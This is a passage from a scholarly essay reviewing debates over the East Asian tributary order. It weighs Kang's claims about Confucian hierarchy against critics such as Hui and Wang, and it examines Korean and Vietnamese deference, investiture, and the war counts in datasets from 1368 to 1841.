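Hui argues that the Confucian tradition justifies war as readily as peace. Its texts approve of war against those who offend benevolence and justice, and the political scientist Iain Johnston has pointed out that this lets a ruler blame any war on his enemy. The Han dynasty (202 BCE–220 CE) promoted Confucianism and also conquered northern Korea and northern Vietnam. Hui borrows the sociologist Ann Swidler's image of culture as a toolkit from which people take whatever justifies what they have chosen to do. If Confucian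 ideas accompanied both invasion and restraint, they can't explain why an emperor chose one over the other.

Kang could answer that a rule such as "punish disobedient kings and spare obedient ones" would produce both war and peace, and would still explain which neighbours suffered. The Ming invasion of Vietnam in 1406 partly fits this rule, since the Hồ had overthrown the family the Ming recognized, but the annexation that followed does not, because punishing a usurper doesn't require abolishing the kingdom.

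"China" is just as hard to define. The Chinese name *zhongguo*, now usually translated "Middle Kingdom", originally meant several "central states" that fought one another for centuries. Later, the Manchus were supposedly nomads when they invaded Korea, but soon afterwards they ruled from Beijing and counted as the leaders of the Confucian world. Hui's best evidence comes from this change. Educated Koreans, Vietnamese and Japanese all despised the Manchus, and each people thought itself a better guardian of Confucian civilization. If respect for China's moral standing had held the order together, Korean deference should have collapsed when the Manchus took Beijing in 1644, but it continued for another two and a half centuries.

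In 1637 the Manchus imposed terms that required Korea to hand over two princes as hostages, supply troops for Manchu campaigns, stop building fortifications and send back refugees. Hui cites the historian Timothy Brook, who traces these demands to Mongol practice. Kang replies that Koreans would not have debated whether the Qing were civilized if the relationship had rested on coercion alone. The debates show that Koreans cared about Confucian standards, but not that those standards decided whether the Korean court sent tribute missions.

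Hui thinks scholars who write of Chinese "hegemony" have read too much into borrowed customs. Chinese writing was the region's common language, and a Korean who used it was no more submitting to China than someone who writes in English today is submitting to the United States. The Vietnamese elite could revere the Chinese classics while hating the Chinese state. Hui also points out that Buddhism connected far more of Asia than Confucianism did, and that some Chinese monks called India the "central country" and said they came from the borderlands.

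Her critique weakens claims about thousands of years of Confucian harmony more than it weakens Kang's narrower claim about investiture and missions. A Korean king could despise the Qing and still know exactly what rank they gave him and what they would accept from him. That understanding may prevent quarrels even when neither side admires the other.

### What power alone leaves unexplained

Military power alone does not easily explain what happened after Vietnam had expelled the Ming by 1428. In the following centuries, the conquest and balancing that realists predict were unusual between China and its Confucian neighbours. No later dynasty annexed Korea or Vietnam, and the two countries formed no alliance against China, while China kept fighting on the steppe. Kang argues that Chinese predominance cannot by itself explain both the relative peace with these neighbours and the wars on the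 steppe, because China was predominant in both places during the same period.

Korea did some internal balancing. When King Taejong of Joseon learned that the Yongle emperor had invaded Vietnam, he told his officials to serve the Ming "with utmost integrity" and also to strengthen fortifications and store supplies. Hui takes this as evidence that fear of a similar invasion lay behind sadae. Taejong does seem to have thought deference useful but not sufficient.

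Kang also cites a survey of more than 2,000 years of world history, led by the political scientist William Wohlforth and co-written by Kang, which found that balancing is far from a universal law. This counts against Waltz, but it supports Kang less than he suggests, because if weaker states in many regions failed to balance, the same failure in East Asia needs no special Confucian explanation.

Kang's strongest example is an early eighteenth-century border negotiation between the Qing and Joseon, studied by the historian Andre Schmid. The Qing never threatened force. Korean resistance "vanished" when their envoy produced an imperial decree, yet the outcome slightly favoured Korea, and the border remained stable until the Qing fell. Kang asks why a piece of paper had such authority. Wang could answer that the Koreans remembered 1637, so the Qing had no need to threaten them. When a superior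 makes no threats, it is hard to tell whether others obey out of fear or because they accept its authority as legitimate. The favourable border is harder for Wang to explain, because a state that takes what it can would have taken more.

An explanation of the peace based on power therefore also has to include what rulers stood to gain or lose by using force. Distance made force harder to use. Hui cites the political scientist Manjeet Pardesi, who thinks that distance and the gap in strength were enough to make war between China and its neighbours very unlikely. Hui also argues that Chinese rulers learned from failed campaigns to expect resistance. The danger each neighbour posed mattered too, because steppe cavalry could threaten Beijing but a Vietnamese army could not. So did the weaker states' access to useful allies. Korea and Vietnam, for example, were poorly placed to help each other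 because China lay between them.

These additions make the theory more plausible but change what it explains. Relative strength still explains who bowed to whom, and the Song evidence for that is hard to dispute. It no longer explains whether the stronger side attacked, which now depends on the likely losses and gains. Deference can make an attack less attractive, because it reduces the gain from conquest and a king who sends regular missions is easier to watch and less alarming. It would matter most where conquest was possible but barely worthwhile. Where conquest was easy and the land valuable, the power view gives no reason to expect that deference would have saved anyone.

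## The view that deference was a tool of the weaker side

Kang and Yuan-kang Wang explain why a weaker king would defer to the emperor. Other scholars focus more on how he used that deference. They think Korea and Vietnam won their self-rule through constant diplomacy within the ritual, and that a court could perform every ceremony correctly and still lose its country.

In *China and Vietnam: The Politics of Asymmetry* (2006), the political scientist Brantly Womack explains why the weaker side did most of the work of managing the relationship. Vietnam was one of many concerns in Beijing and seldom the most urgent, whereas a Vietnamese king could lose his throne over a quarrel with China. The Vietnamese court therefore watched China closely and was quick to see threats, while the Chinese court paid little attention until something went wrong and then tended to overreact. Womack thinks ritual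 kept these misreadings from escalating, because the weaker side regularly assured the stronger that it accepted its lower position, and the stronger regularly acknowledged that the weaker governed itself.

This exchange suggests one advantage of being weak, though it doesn't solve the commitment problem. The weaker court usually understood the stronger one much better than the stronger one understood it.

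### How early Joseon settled with the Ming

The Mongols took northern Korea in 1258, and Goryeo recovered it in 1356. In 1388 the Ming demanded the land. Goryeo petitioned them through an envoy, arguing that the land had long been Korean, and also sent an army towards Liaodong. One of the army's commanders, Yi Seong-gye, turned his troops around at the Yalu river and seized power. According to Hui, he then pledged submission to the Ming in exchange for keeping the disputed territory, and Korea kept it without a fight.

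The pledge was probably not the only reason. The Ming were still at war with the Mongols in 1388 and had little to gain from a second war. The Koreans had also just shown that they were willing to mobilize.

Relations stayed bad for another decade. In 1398 a Korean minister was planning a new march on Liaodong when Yi's son, the future King Taejong, killed him in a coup. In 1402 the Yongle emperor took the Ming throne from his nephew in a civil war. Luckily for Taejong, this gave the emperor an unusually strong reason to want recognition from foreign kings. Taejong promptly congratulated him and asked for a new patent and seal, which arrived the next year.

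Taejong's deference was calculated. He strengthened fortifications while deferring to the Ming, and complained that he had to "endure" them and hold back his anger. An earlier king, Gongmin of Goryeo, was less patient. He avoided meeting a Ming envoy who came to put up a stone marking Korea's lower status, and threw the stone away afterwards.

### Holding the emperor to his own ideals

Sixiang Wang's 2023 book *Boundless Winds of Empire* examines how this unstable relationship became steady. Sixiang Wang thinks Joseon's diplomats made the tributary system peaceful by persuading the Ming to act as a moral empire, whereas most accounts say the system was peaceful by nature. Huh's review *Joseon* (2024) describes the method as persuading and cajoling the empire in its own language.

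Korean letters praised the emperor as heir to great rulers who had respected loyal kingdoms. If he accepted the praise, he also accepted that standard, so bullying an obedient king would make him look unworthy of his title. After enough repetition, officials on both sides came to treat the standard as normal.

Joseon's officials learned this from Goryeo's dealings with the Mongols. In 1323 some members of the Yuan court wanted to turn Goryeo into an ordinary province. The Korean scholar Yi Jehyeon objected that Khubilai Khan, the founder of the Yuan, had promised to let the kingdom keep its own customs. It was more awkward for a Yuan emperor to overrule Khubilai than to overrule a Korean, and the plan was never carried out.

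Sixiang Wang's examples from the Ming period include several practical gains for Korea. The Ming stopped demanding gold and silver as tribute, allowed Korea to buy water buffalo horn (used in military bows) again, and relaxed the rules that kept Korean envoys shut in their Beijing hostel. Joseon also spent almost two centuries asking the Ming to correct an official text that named the wrong man as Yi Seong-gye's father, and eventually succeeded.

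The court also tried to influence Ming envoys in Seoul. Korean officials exchanged poems with them and published these in the *Brilliant Flower Anthologies*. Korean records often made the envoys look more virtuous than they had been, which gave the next envoy a reputation to live up to. Joseon also wanted the Ming to regard Korea as an old civilization, so it invoked Gija, a sage who had supposedly come from ancient China to rule Korea. Early Joseon officials looked for evidence of his arrival and found none, but the court later produced relics of him in Pyongyang and showed them to visiting Ming envoys.

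Huh admires the book but doubts that all this was strategy. He cites the historian Choe Jongseok, who argues that Joseon's founders sincerely wanted to live by the rules of a universal civilization, including the rules for a vassal. They bowed towards the distant emperor in ceremonies at their own palace. They stopped offering the sacrifice to Heaven, which was reserved for emperors. When they wrote the history of Goryeo, they put its kings under the heading for noble houses. The Ming had not asked for any of this and would have seen little of it, so it's hard to explain as a performance for them.

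This is good evidence that many Koreans believed in the hierarchy, but not that their diplomacy was artless, since a sincere believer can also argue skilfully for buffalo horn. Huh's other complaint, that the book makes almost no comparison with Vietnam or Liuqiu, is more damaging. Without that comparison, we can't judge whether Joseon's methods were unusual or whether they protected its self-rule. Vietnam kept its self-rule for most of the same period without anything like Joseon's private observance, which suggests the ruler's sincerity was not essential.

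### Sixteen investitures

In *Diplomatic Ritual as a Power Resource*, Lee (2016) asks how Korea survived beside China for more than 2,000 years without being annexed. She studies one ritual, investiture, in all sixteen cases between Joseon and the Ming from 1392 to 1644, one for each king who took the throne in that period.

Lee's answer draws on research into how rituals work and has three parts. First, investiture was regular and precise. Each side knew what the other should do, so it could tell when something had changed. Second, the ritual was ambiguous. The Ming court could see it as appointing a king, while the Korean court saw it as confirming one it had already chosen. Third, each side could manipulate the symbols, for instance by granting or withholding a seal. Lee concludes that by seeking and granting investiture, the two courts showed each other that they still accepted the existing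 arrangement.

But the ritual also gave the Ming a means of pressure, which Lee calls "negative soft power". A king who had told his subjects that the emperor's approval mattered was in trouble if it did not come. Yi Seong-gye had still not received it when he gave up the throne. Gwanghaegun, who became king in 1608, was a younger son, and the Ming had repeatedly refused to recognize him as heir. They sent officials to Seoul to question his elder brother before they invested Gwanghaegun in 1609. King Injo, who overthrew Gwanghaegun in 1623, did not receive full investiture until 1625, and in the meantime the Ming pressed him for help against the Manchus.

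Investiture could also protect a ruler without protecting his country. In Korea, Prince Suyang used his contacts with the Ming to help take the throne from his young nephew in 1455. The historian Keith Taylor, commenting on Baldanza's *Ming China and Vietnam* (2016), says that Vietnamese leaders used relations with China both to secure the border and to gain leverage over domestic rivals.

Lee's sixteen cases are better evidence of how investiture worked than of why Korea survived. The Ming didn't annex Korea in any of them, even when they delayed investiture, so the cases can't show that the ritual prevented annexation. Hui, drawing on Lee's later work, also points out that Korean deference was unsteady in the early years, when policy swung between compliance and open challenge four times in under thirty years. In Hui's reading, Lee's evidence shows that Korean leaders used the ritual to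 limit Chinese control, which makes it odd that Lee still calls the order Chinese hegemony.

### Emperor at home, king abroad

Vietnamese rulers called themselves king in letters to China and emperor at home. *‘Emperor at home, king abroad’* (Varnay, 2025) traces this practice to an earlier kingdom, Nanyue, which covered northern Vietnam and part of southern China in the second century BCE. Its founder, Zhao Tuo, accepted the title of king from the Han dynasty in 196 BCE. When the Han later banned iron sales to Nanyue, he declared himself emperor and raided the border. A new Han emperor sent an envoy to reprimand him. Zhao apologized, promised tribute and publicly gave up the imperial title. But he went on using it inside Nanyue and called himself king only when he sent envoys to the Han.

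Vietnamese rulers did much the same after their country broke away from China in the tenth century. Their subjects called China the "Northern Country" and their own the "Southern Country", as if the two were a pair.

The Vietnamese court adjusted the investiture ceremony. In Chinese ritual a ruler faced south and his subjects faced north, but when Chinese envoys came to confer the title, the Vietnamese arranged the ceremony from east to west, which suited a meeting of equals. After the Ming fell, the Vietnamese court let Ming refugees keep honouring Ming emperors, although the Qing claimed to rule everyone under Heaven. It also made Qing traders give up their Manchu hairstyle and dress, which the Vietnamese considered barbaric.

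Varnay argues that the two claims could coexist because Vietnam's rulers made them in different places. Chinese embassies came rarely and saw mostly what their hosts showed them. Travel was slow, and governments on both sides controlled who crossed the border. The Chinese court did know about the imperial title, but ignoring it was much easier than sending an army through the hills to suppress it. In an extreme case, Liuqiu kept sending tribute to China after a Japanese domain conquered the islands in 1609. Whenever Chinese envoys visited, Japanese officials hid in a village, and if the envoys asked to see it, the plan was to show them the neighbouring village instead.

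Vietnamese lords used similar methods on their own emperors. From the late sixteenth century the Trịnh family controlled the north but claimed to serve the Lê emperor, and justified its wars against the Nguyễn lords in the south by accusing them of disloyalty to him. The stronger side deferred to the weaker here because the Lê name was still useful.

The practice sometimes failed. Varnay lists four Chinese invasions, beginning in 981, 1075, 1406 and 1788, and attributes them to China's belief that it had a right to intervene when Vietnamese claims challenged its own. That explanation fits the war of 1075 poorly, because a Vietnamese army had crossed into Song territory first. Each of the other three invasions followed the overthrow of a ruling house that China had recognized. Calling oneself emperor at home seems to have been far less dangerous than deposing a king whom the Chinese emperor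 had invested.

The title could still cause alarm. Baldanza shows that Ming officials grew anxious in the 1530s as they learned how freely Vietnam's new ruler used the language of empire. They regarded classical learning as China's own, while educated Vietnamese considered themselves equal heirs to it. In this dispute, the Vietnamese drew the vocabulary to claim equality from the same shared culture that Kang credits with producing agreement about rank.

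### The argument over Vietnam's name

The Qing statutes present the name "Việt Nam" as the emperor's gift. In Baldanza's account, drawn from the annals of both courts, the naming looks much more like a negotiation. In 1802 the new ruler, Nguyễn Phúc Ánh, asked the Jiaqing emperor to recognize his country as Nan Yue, the Chinese form of "Nam Việt" and the name of Zhao Tuo's old kingdom. That kingdom had included the Chinese provinces of Guangdong and Guangxi. The emperor suspected a territorial claim, refused, and ordered tighter security on the border.

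Nguyễn Phúc Ánh sent three more letters and threatened to refuse investiture if he did not get the name. The emperor then proposed reversing the two words. Putting "Viet" first acknowledged the country's historic territory, and putting "Nam" (south) last avoided confusion with the older kingdom. Both sides accepted this and called it a success. The Qing annals praised the deference of the Vietnamese letters, while the Nguyễn annals said the emperor had "feared losing our friendship". The Qing kept using "Annan", and the Nguyễn later renamed the country Đại Nam, the "Great South".

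Baldanza calls the outcome a draw, which was a good result for a much weaker state. It shows that a tributary could also use investiture as leverage. The emperor wanted the Nguyễn to accept his title, so they could threaten to do without it. But the dispute was over a name, so it doesn't prove that the same threat would have worked over land or taxes.

### The surrender of 1540

Mạc Đăng Dung took the Vietnamese throne from the Lê in 1527, and Lê loyalists asked the Ming for help. According to the official Chinese histories, the Ming massed nearly 120,000 troops at the border and offered 20,000 pieces of gold for the heads of Mạc and his son. Mạc was terrified and surrendered in person in 1540.

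Baldanza thinks the troop figure is probably exaggerated and points out that the Mạc and the Ming had never fought a battle. Mạc Đăng Dung was no longer the reigning emperor when he crossed the border to surrender. He had overseen his grandson's accession earlier that year, and the grandson stayed safely in the capital. Baldanza describes the surrender as political theatre, arranged by officials on both sides who wanted to prevent a war.

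The key figure on the Chinese side was Cai Jing, the governor-general of Guangdong and Guangxi. He had recently put down a rebellion in Guangxi, knew how unstable the region was, and had advised the emperor against attacking Vietnam. The emperor agreed but changed his mind a year later. Cai and like-minded colleagues now had to carry out a policy they opposed, so they looked for a way to give the emperor a victory without a campaign.

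Early in 1538, Mạc learned from the Ming side that he would not be executed if he tied himself with rope, surrendered in person and handed over maps. Lê Lợi, the founder of the Lê dynasty, had set a precedent by "surrendering" to the Ming in 1427, after defeating their army. Over the next two years Mạc's petition went through several drafts, with Cai and another official advising on the wording, and became steadily more formal and conciliatory. Some of the drafts are hard to authenticate, so the exact sequence is uncertain.

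Mạc gave up four small frontier districts with about 844 households and 3,470 people. The Ming also lowered Vietnam's status from a kingdom to a native chieftaincy and gave its ruler the title Pacification Commander. In return they recognized the Mạc and dropped their stated aim of restoring the Lê. The emperor had wanted war, even if it meant annexing the country, and the exiled Lê had wanted their throne back. Baldanza judges that Mạc Đăng Dung was the only party who got what he wanted, though Cai and his colleagues seem to have done nearly as well. An illustrated Chinese account of 1571 celebrated the result with the caption "now in just one morning they are submissive".

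Varnay takes a darker view of the settlement, treating the lower rank as a Chinese attempt to undercut Vietnam's claim to autonomy. The loss of rank lasted. Even after the Lê recovered the capital in 1592, the Ming refused to restore the title of king, and they kept a rival to the Lê alive by continuing to recognize what was left of the Mạc. But the Ming did not take over the government of Vietnam. Mạc gave up rank in 1540 but kept control, and his grandson continued to rule.

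The case supports the view that deference was a tool, but both sides used it. Chinese officials suggested the ceremony, helped write the petition, and presented the result in Beijing as a triumph. Without their help, Mạc's skill might not have been enough.

### A superior who did not care about his reputation

The method Sixiang Wang describes puts pressure on a ruler who wants to look virtuous. A Chinese emperor usually did, because his ministers quoted the classics at him and official historians would judge his reign. A ruler who didn't care what they thought could have accepted the praise in the Korean letters and still invaded.

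An emperor who cared about his reputation could still go to war if he had a moral excuse. Joseon tried hard not to provide one, while the Hồ gave the Yongle emperor a strong one by overthrowing the Trần and then hiding it from the Ming.

The Mongols are a better test, since they had few Confucian scruples. Yi Jehyeon's petition of 1323 appealed to a promise by the founder of their dynasty. This suggests that an appeal can work on a superior who doesn't share the weaker side's values, as long as he has a standard of his own that he doesn't want to be seen breaking. But Goryeo's royal family had also married into Khubilai's, and the kingdom was already under Mongol control, so the Yuan had little need to abolish it.

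Some of the other techniques depended less on conscience. Mạc's surrender saved the Ming an expensive war and let the emperor claim a success, a bargain even a cynical ruler might accept. It also depended on Chinese officials who disagreed with their emperor and would have had to deal with the consequences of a war. Korean and Vietnamese diplomats would have had very little leverage over a superior that could conquer at little expense, had no one to impress and was not divided internally.

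## How much war there was, and what the counts can show

Kang, his realist critics and the historians of Korean diplomacy disagree about why China so seldom attacked Korea and Vietnam after 1368, and for a long time nobody had systematic figures on how often it did. Kang and several co-authors have since counted violent incidents in Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese sources. The resulting *Early Modern East Asian Dataset*, from the University of Southern California, has about 1,400 entries. The counts are good evidence that war between China and these two neighbours was rare, but much weaker evidence that hierarchy was the reason.

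### What the Vietnamese court recorded

For Vietnam, Kang and colleagues used an official history that Emperor Tự Đức commissioned in 1859 and the court published in 1884. Its compilers drew on Chinese and Vietnamese texts to write a year-by-year account of the country's past up to 1789. For each incident from 1365 onwards, Kang and colleagues recorded who fought and what kind of conflict it was.

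Political scientists often require at least 1,000 battle deaths to call a conflict a war, but the chronicle has no casualty figures, so the team had to judge from its descriptions. They counted an incident as interstate war if it involved an attempt at conquest or a major mobilization, and as a border skirmish if it arose from local conditions. They therefore coded the Ming capture of Hanoi in 1406 as a war and a Cham raid in 1444 as a skirmish. Another incident they coded as a skirmish, a 1701 attempt to fortify the border against a Qing nobleman's incursion, may have involved very little fighting.

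| Type of conflict, 1365–1789 | Incidents | Share of incidents | Years in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate war | 69 | 24.7% | 39 |
| Border skirmish | 18 | 6.5% | 15 |
| Internal revolt | 100 | 35.8% | 56 |
| Struggle over who ruled | 89 | 31.9% | 64 |
| No Vietnamese dynasty involved | 3 | 1.1% | 3 |

External conflicts make up 31.2 percent of the 279 incidents. Kang and colleagues describe the other 68.8 percent as internal, although that figure includes the three incidents in the last row. They conclude that Vietnamese rulers worried much more about rebels and rivals at home than about invasion.

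Their figures for interstate war are inconsistent. In the text they write that Vietnam experienced it in 27 of roughly 400 years, or 7 percent, but their table lists 39 years, or 9.2 percent. They don't explain the difference. War was uncommon on either figure, but twelve years is a large discrepancy in a dataset they stress is detailed.

Neither figure measures war with China alone, because both include Vietnam's wars with Champa and other neighbours. Most of the war entries come from the Ming occupation of 1407–1428. Between 1428 and the end of the chronicle, the Chinese and Vietnamese states fought one war, in 1788–1789. This is the best evidence in the dataset for Kang's view, because China went about 360 years without fighting Vietnam, a neighbour no bigger than one of its own provinces.

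Kang and colleagues understate how often China appears in the chronicle. They write that it features in 8.4 percent of entries, but that figure is its share of all participants (47 of 560), and incidents had two participants on average. If the Chinese state appears at most once per incident, it took part in 47 of the 279 incidents, or about 17 percent. Champa, the next most frequent foreign state, took part in 30.

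A count of fighting also misses successful threats. When the Ming assembled an army on the border in 1540, the Mạc gave up rank and territory without a battle. Fear could also deter Vietnamese attacks on China. Hui (2018), in *When Anti-Eurocentrism Becomes Sinocentrism*, quotes a Ming gazetteer of 1599 whose compilers thought the Vietnamese stayed out of Guangxi only because the local chiefs had stronger troops.

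### The Chinese and Korean lists

Kang, Shaw and Fu assembled more than 1,100 entries from Chinese and Korean sources in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841* (2016). They treat these as direct evidence that cultural consensus, as well as differences in power, keeps hierarchies stable. Kang had already published a breakdown of the two main sources in *Why was there no religious war in premodern East Asia?* (2014). These are a chronology by the Chinese Academy of Military Sciences and a Korean equivalent by the Institute of Military History. Both institutions worked from the dynasties' own records.

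The Chinese chronology has 331 entries for conflict with outsiders between 1368 and 1841. Of these, 244 were clashes with steppe and other Central Asian peoples, 61 were pirate raids, and 26 were battles in wars between East Asian states. Kang warns against treating every entry as a war, because some were minor and a few involved no force.

The Korean list has 327 incidents. More than half, 175, come from two conflicts, the Japanese invasions of 1592–1598 (100) and the Manchu campaigns of 1627–1640 (75). Pirates account for another 110, border skirmishes for 35, and rebellions for only seven.

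This is nearly the reverse of the Vietnamese pattern, where most violence was internal. Joseon was probably more stable at home than Vietnam, but part of the contrast may come from the sources. A military institute writing about a nation's wars has more reason to record invasions than local riots. It would therefore be unwise to assume that Korea's rulers, like Vietnam's, had mostly domestic worries.

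Sources also differ greatly in what they count as one "incident". Kang's Korean source divides the Japanese invasions into a hundred incidents, while Fettweis's *Early Modern War Dataset 1.0* counts 89 years of civil war in Japan as a single conflict. Counting the years with fighting, as Kang and colleagues do for Vietnam, avoids some of this problem, but it gives a border campaign the same weight as the destruction of a state.

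### Two wars, or several more

Kang's best-known figure is a count of only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. Whether that is right depends on who qualifies as a member of the group.

| War | In Kang's count of two? | Reason, or point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Ming invasion of Vietnam, 1407–1428 | Yes | None |
| Japanese invasion of Korea, 1592–1598 | Yes | None |
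| Manchu conquest of China, 1618–1644 | No | He classes the Manchus as nomads |
| Manchu invasions of Korea, 1627 and 1637 | No | Same reason, but his Korean table calls them interstate war |
| Qing conquest of Xinjiang and Tibet, 1690–1757 | No | The opponents were Inner Asian peoples |
| Qing war in Vietnam, 1788–1789 | No | Absent from his list, but a war in the Vietnamese data |
| Opium War, 1839–1841 | No | Britain was an outside power |

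The omission of the 1788 war between the Qing and Vietnam is the easiest to correct. Hui (2017), in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, points out that by Kang's own criteria the total should be three. Kang probably missed this war because he relied mainly on the Chinese chronology, and his counts show no war between the Qing and another East Asian state. Chinese records describe a force of 8,000 men, of whom about 5,000 came back, whereas Vietnamese records describe the rout of 200,000.

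The Manchu invasions matter more for Korea, because they forced Joseon to change its overlord in 1637. Kang leaves them out because the Manchus did not yet belong to the Confucian world. Hui objects that he treats the same people as nomads when they attack Korea and as Chinese when they conquer Xinjiang a few decades later. Kang's Korean table, which lists the Manchu campaigns as interstate war, supports her objection.

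Even with the list corrected, East Asia's record differs from Europe's. Hui accepts that three wars in 474 years is still very few. The political scientist Yuhua Wang, reviewing *State Formation through Emulation*, a 2022 book by Chin-Hao Huang and Kang, agrees that East Asia had fewer external wars than Europe but stresses that the wars it had made and destroyed states. Turchin, in *Pax Sinica AD 1368-1841*, estimates that intense warfare eliminated more than 90 percent of Europe's states between 1450 and 1900. Neither war in Kang's count permanently eliminated any of the four states.

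The comparison with Europe somewhat favours East Asia. Four states form only six pairs, and two of those (Korea and Vietnam, Japan and Vietnam) were too far apart to have much to fight about. Europe had far more states and shared borders. A fair comparison would count wars per pair of neighbours and define war the same way in both regions.

### The wars on the steppe

Kang's critics object most strongly to his leaving out wars with steppe peoples. By his own figures, these make up almost three quarters of China's recorded conflicts with outsiders, or roughly one every two years. Hui argues that Kang's division between Confucian states and nomads makes historical Asia peaceful "by definitional fiat".

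Kang defends the division by arguing that states had fixed borders, government institutions, shared rules of diplomacy and Confucian culture, and that nomads lacked them. Hui thinks states and nomads differed only by degree in each of these. The Manchus and the Zunghars built administrations, and Kang himself writes that nomads accepted the basic rules of the tribute order. Japan, which Kang includes among the states, was less centralized than Korea or Vietnam and never fully accepted China's primacy.

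Leaving out the steppe is reasonable if the claim is only that these four states rarely fought each other. Similarly, wars between democracies and dictatorships don't refute the claim some scholars make that democracies don't go to war with one another. But counts that leave out the steppe can't show that the region as a whole was peaceful, or that the Chinese court was reluctant to use force.

The number of steppe conflicts fell from 192 under the Ming to 52 under the Qing before 1841, partly because the Qing conquered the peoples they had been fighting. They destroyed the Zunghars in what the historian Peter Perdue calls a genocide. Kang writes on Rorotoko, a website where authors discuss their books, that the frontier became a border only when China and Russia expanded into it and left the nomads nowhere to go. The later decades of quiet there clearly did not result from the nomads accepting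 a place in the hierarchy, even though they look the same as the peace with Vietnam in a table of incidents.

### What a real comparison would need

The main limit of the Vietnamese data, which Kang and colleagues concede, is that they cover no period without hierarchy, so we can't compare the amount of war with and without it. The tributary relationship was also in place before the wars of 1406 and 1788, so it can't by itself explain why war came then but not in the centuries between.

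Earlier centuries would supply some of the missing variation. The data begin in 1365, so they exclude the Mongol invasions of Vietnam in 1257, 1284 and 1287, even though these fall within the eight centuries that Kang and colleagues describe as a single stable relationship. Still earlier data would add the Song invasions of Vietnam and the Sui (598–614) and Tang (645–668) campaigns in Korea. Hui complains that scholars habitually generalize from the Ming and Qing to all of Chinese history. Kang had argued in 2014 that 2,500 years of history are not one case, and that scholars should study one era carefully before comparing it with others. That is a good reason to start with the Ming, but scholars still need to make the comparison.

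The record may not show that formal deference protected a country. Vietnam's ruler sent tribute and received a title in the 970s, but the Song invaded in 981, after his family had lost the throne. Perhaps the ritual gave protection only once it had become routine, but testing this would require comparing early and late tributaries.

Another approach is to compare neighbours in the same period. Japan sent missions to the Ming only intermittently and stayed outside the tribute order from the early seventeenth century, yet it fought no war with China between 1598 and 1841. The sea probably explains much of this, but Japan's case shows that a neighbour could have peace without deference. In counting two wars, Kang nevertheless credits the tribute order with those two centuries of peace.

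Champa, by contrast, suggests that deference did not always protect a weaker state. Kang and colleagues report that the Chams paid tribute to the Vietnamese court well into the eighteenth century while Vietnam gradually took their land. The Chams had also appealed to China, which intervened only briefly. Kang could reply that Champa lacked the Confucian institutions that Vietnam shared with China. If so, deference was not enough, and the protection came from shared culture or from the strength that such institutions gave a state.

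Korea's relations with the Manchus come closer to a before-and-after test. Manchu armies invaded twice in ten years while Joseon remained loyal to the Ming, and never again after it submitted in 1637. This fits Kang's theory better than his list of wars suggests, because the list omits the invasions. But deference was only one of several things that changed. Korea also had to give hostages and lost the right to build fortifications, and from 1644 the Manchus had China to govern.

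The Mongols may offer the most useful test. In 1571 their leader Altan Khan agreed to respect Ming borders and accepted a Ming title. Researchers could use the 192 Ming-era steppe conflicts to compare how often his followers clashed with the Ming before and after that date. A sharp fall would suggest that agreement on rank can reduce violence even without a shared Confucian culture. Researchers would still have to separate its effect from that of trade, because the 1571 settlement also opened frontier markets.

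## How much self-rule Korea and Vietnam had

From the end of the Ming occupation of Vietnam in 1428 until about 1870, no Chinese officials administered Korea or Vietnam. China did limit what their rulers could do in some areas, and it limited Korea's kings more than Vietnam's. War was rare, but that does not settle how far the two countries governed themselves, because a country can be at peace with a stronger neighbour and still take orders from it.

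| Area | Korea under the Joseon | Vietnam after 1428 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Own laws, plus the Ming penal code by choice | Own laws, though the code of 1815 largely copied the Qing one |
| Taxes and appointments | Under the king's control | Under the ruler's control |
| Succession | Settled in Seoul, but the Ming could delay recognition | Settled in Vietnam, but China sometimes backed a rival |
| Army | Own army, with Chinese demands for troops and, after 1637, a ban on building fortifications | Own army, without Chinese limits |
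| Foreign relations | Free towards Japan, restricted towards the peoples of Manchuria | Free, including wars of conquest |
| Goods and people sent to China | Heavy in the early fifteenth century and again after 1637 | Light |

### Korea's government at home

Joseon's kings collected their own taxes and chose their officials through their own examinations. The historian Kirk Larsen points out in *Comforting fictions* that neither court kept a permanent representative in the other's capital, so the Ming had nobody in Seoul to supervise daily government. Korea also kept hereditary slavery and a hereditary elite. Koreans traced both to the sage Gija, although few people thought of them as Chinese institutions.

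The succession of 1418 is good evidence that the Ming did not interfere in Korean politics. In the autumn of 1407 King Taejong had sent his thirteen-year-old heir to Nanjing, then the Ming capital, where the Yongle emperor received the boy three times around the New Year and gave him many presents. In 1418 Taejong disinherited this prince for cruelty and debauchery and abdicated in favour of his third son, Sejong. The emperor had a personal tie to the eldest son and a Confucian argument for preferring him, but he sent a eunuch to invest Sejong. Henry Tsai, in *Perpetual Happiness*, a biography of the emperor, takes this as proof that the Ming left their vassals' internal affairs alone.

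Yi Seong-gye and Gwanghaegun had more trouble getting recognition, but Yi ruled for six years without full investiture, and Gwanghaegun took the throne even though the Ming had refused to accept him as heir. The Ming never used investiture to put their own candidate on the Korean throne.

### Korea's foreign relations

Joseon dealt with Japan and Liuqiu much as it liked. But its dealings with the Jurchens, who lived on both sides of its northern border, worried the Ming because Liaodong was close to Beijing. Larsen notes that Joseon enlisted Jurchen chiefs as vassals and demanded tribute from them, much as the Ming did with Joseon. It also raided them. Between 1434 and 1449 it built six garrisons along the Tumen river, although the Ming opposed its northward expansion.

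The Ming objected more effectively in 1459, when they learned that King Sejo had been granting Korean titles to Jurchen leaders. The emperor accused him of disobedience, and Sejo, though angry, told the Jurchens to stop visiting. Until then the Koreans had tried to avoid trouble by keeping Jurchen visitors out of the country whenever Ming envoys were in Seoul.

Joseon could also use its low rank as an excuse. When it did not want to talk to the Jurchens in the early seventeenth century or to Westerners in the nineteenth, it replied that a vassal could not conduct diplomacy. Larsen thinks this was either "astonishing historical amnesia" or a convenient pretext, and Korea's long record of diplomacy makes a pretext much more likely.

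In 1845 the British warship *Samarang* surveyed the Korean coast and asked for trade. According to Dong-uk Lee's *The Qing Dynasty's Response to the Question of "Tributary States"* (2023), Korea's Joseon government asked the Qing to declare Korea closed to foreign ships. The emperor told his commissioner in Guangdong to persuade the British to stay away. In 1840 Joseon had chosen not to report a similar visit because it was too much bother. Joseon therefore decided for itself when to involve the Qing, at least while the Western powers were only making inquiries.

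### What the Ming took from Korea

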